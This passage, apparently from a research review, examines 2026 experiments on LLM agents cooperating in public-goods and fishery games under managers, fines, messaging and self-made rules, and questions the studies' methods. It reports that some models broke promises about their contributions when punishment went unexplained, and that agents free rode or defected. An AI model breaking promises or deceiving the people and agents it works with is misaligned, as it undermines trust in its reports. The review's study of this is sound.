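Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, made one member of each five-agent group a manager who could punish and reward the others. The manager had 10 punishment tokens per round, each taking 3 from its target. An agent gained 13.6 by keeping all 20 of its own tokens, so the manager could cancel the gains of two such free riders but not three.

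Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of its decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. For Qwen Plus, the share rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increases to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also send messages, and the baseline groups could not. In a separate experiment, groups that could send messages but had no manager reached 95 per cent with Grok and 62 per cent with Qwen, so the threat of punishment may have added very little.

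The mixed-model groups are a better test, because they could communicate whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen and by half a point in the mix that did not. An enforcer seems to matter mainly when some members would otherwise free ride.

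The experiment's results call for caution. A contribution of a single token counted as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent in the baseline while giving only half its money. The results also varied a great deal between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another, although the conditions were apparently identical, with no manager and no messages. Each condition had only five runs, and the published averages have no margins of error.

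Punishment without an explanation may also have encouraged lying. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions when everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, but they broke between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent of their promises when the punished models learned only that they had lost tokens. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the human experiments in which a message made a penalty more effective.

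### Betrayal, reprimands and shared rules

Language models learn from human writing, so they may imitate resentment without being programmed to. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents kept more of their points for themselves after their own group betrayed them. A public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or the return of the points. When a single member was involved in a scandal, the others gave less to that member but did not hold it against the whole group. If agents react to a group fine in the same way, they may blame the violator when they know who it is and withdraw from the group when they do not.

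Designers can also write such tendencies into the instructions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses "altruistic" and "selfish" agents that differ in how much they fish and how readily they punish. The fishery is deliberately set close to collapse so that punishment makes a visible difference. Such simulations can show how a sanction might work, but they are likely to exaggerate its importance in less fragile systems.

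In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed and voted on rules for a shared fishery. Letting them make their own rules raised the rate at which whole communities survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery could not feed all five. The gain reflects self-government as a whole, so it does not show how much sanctions contributed.

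Individual and shared success have also been compared as criteria for evolving agents' instructions. In an experiment cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents ended up defecting when the most successful individuals passed on their instructions, but stayed cooperative when instructions were selected by group success. A shared signal is noisier, but it can produce better behaviour when the individual signal rewards free riding.

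Guzman Piedrahita, Teo and Seyedin, each with colleagues, let an agent or a manager punish chosen individuals. None of the three studies compared this with a penalty on the whole group or gave agents different attitudes to risk. Their results show that language models respond to sanctions in very different ways, but not whether a group fine would make those models comply more, or whether cautious agents would be the first to stop complying.
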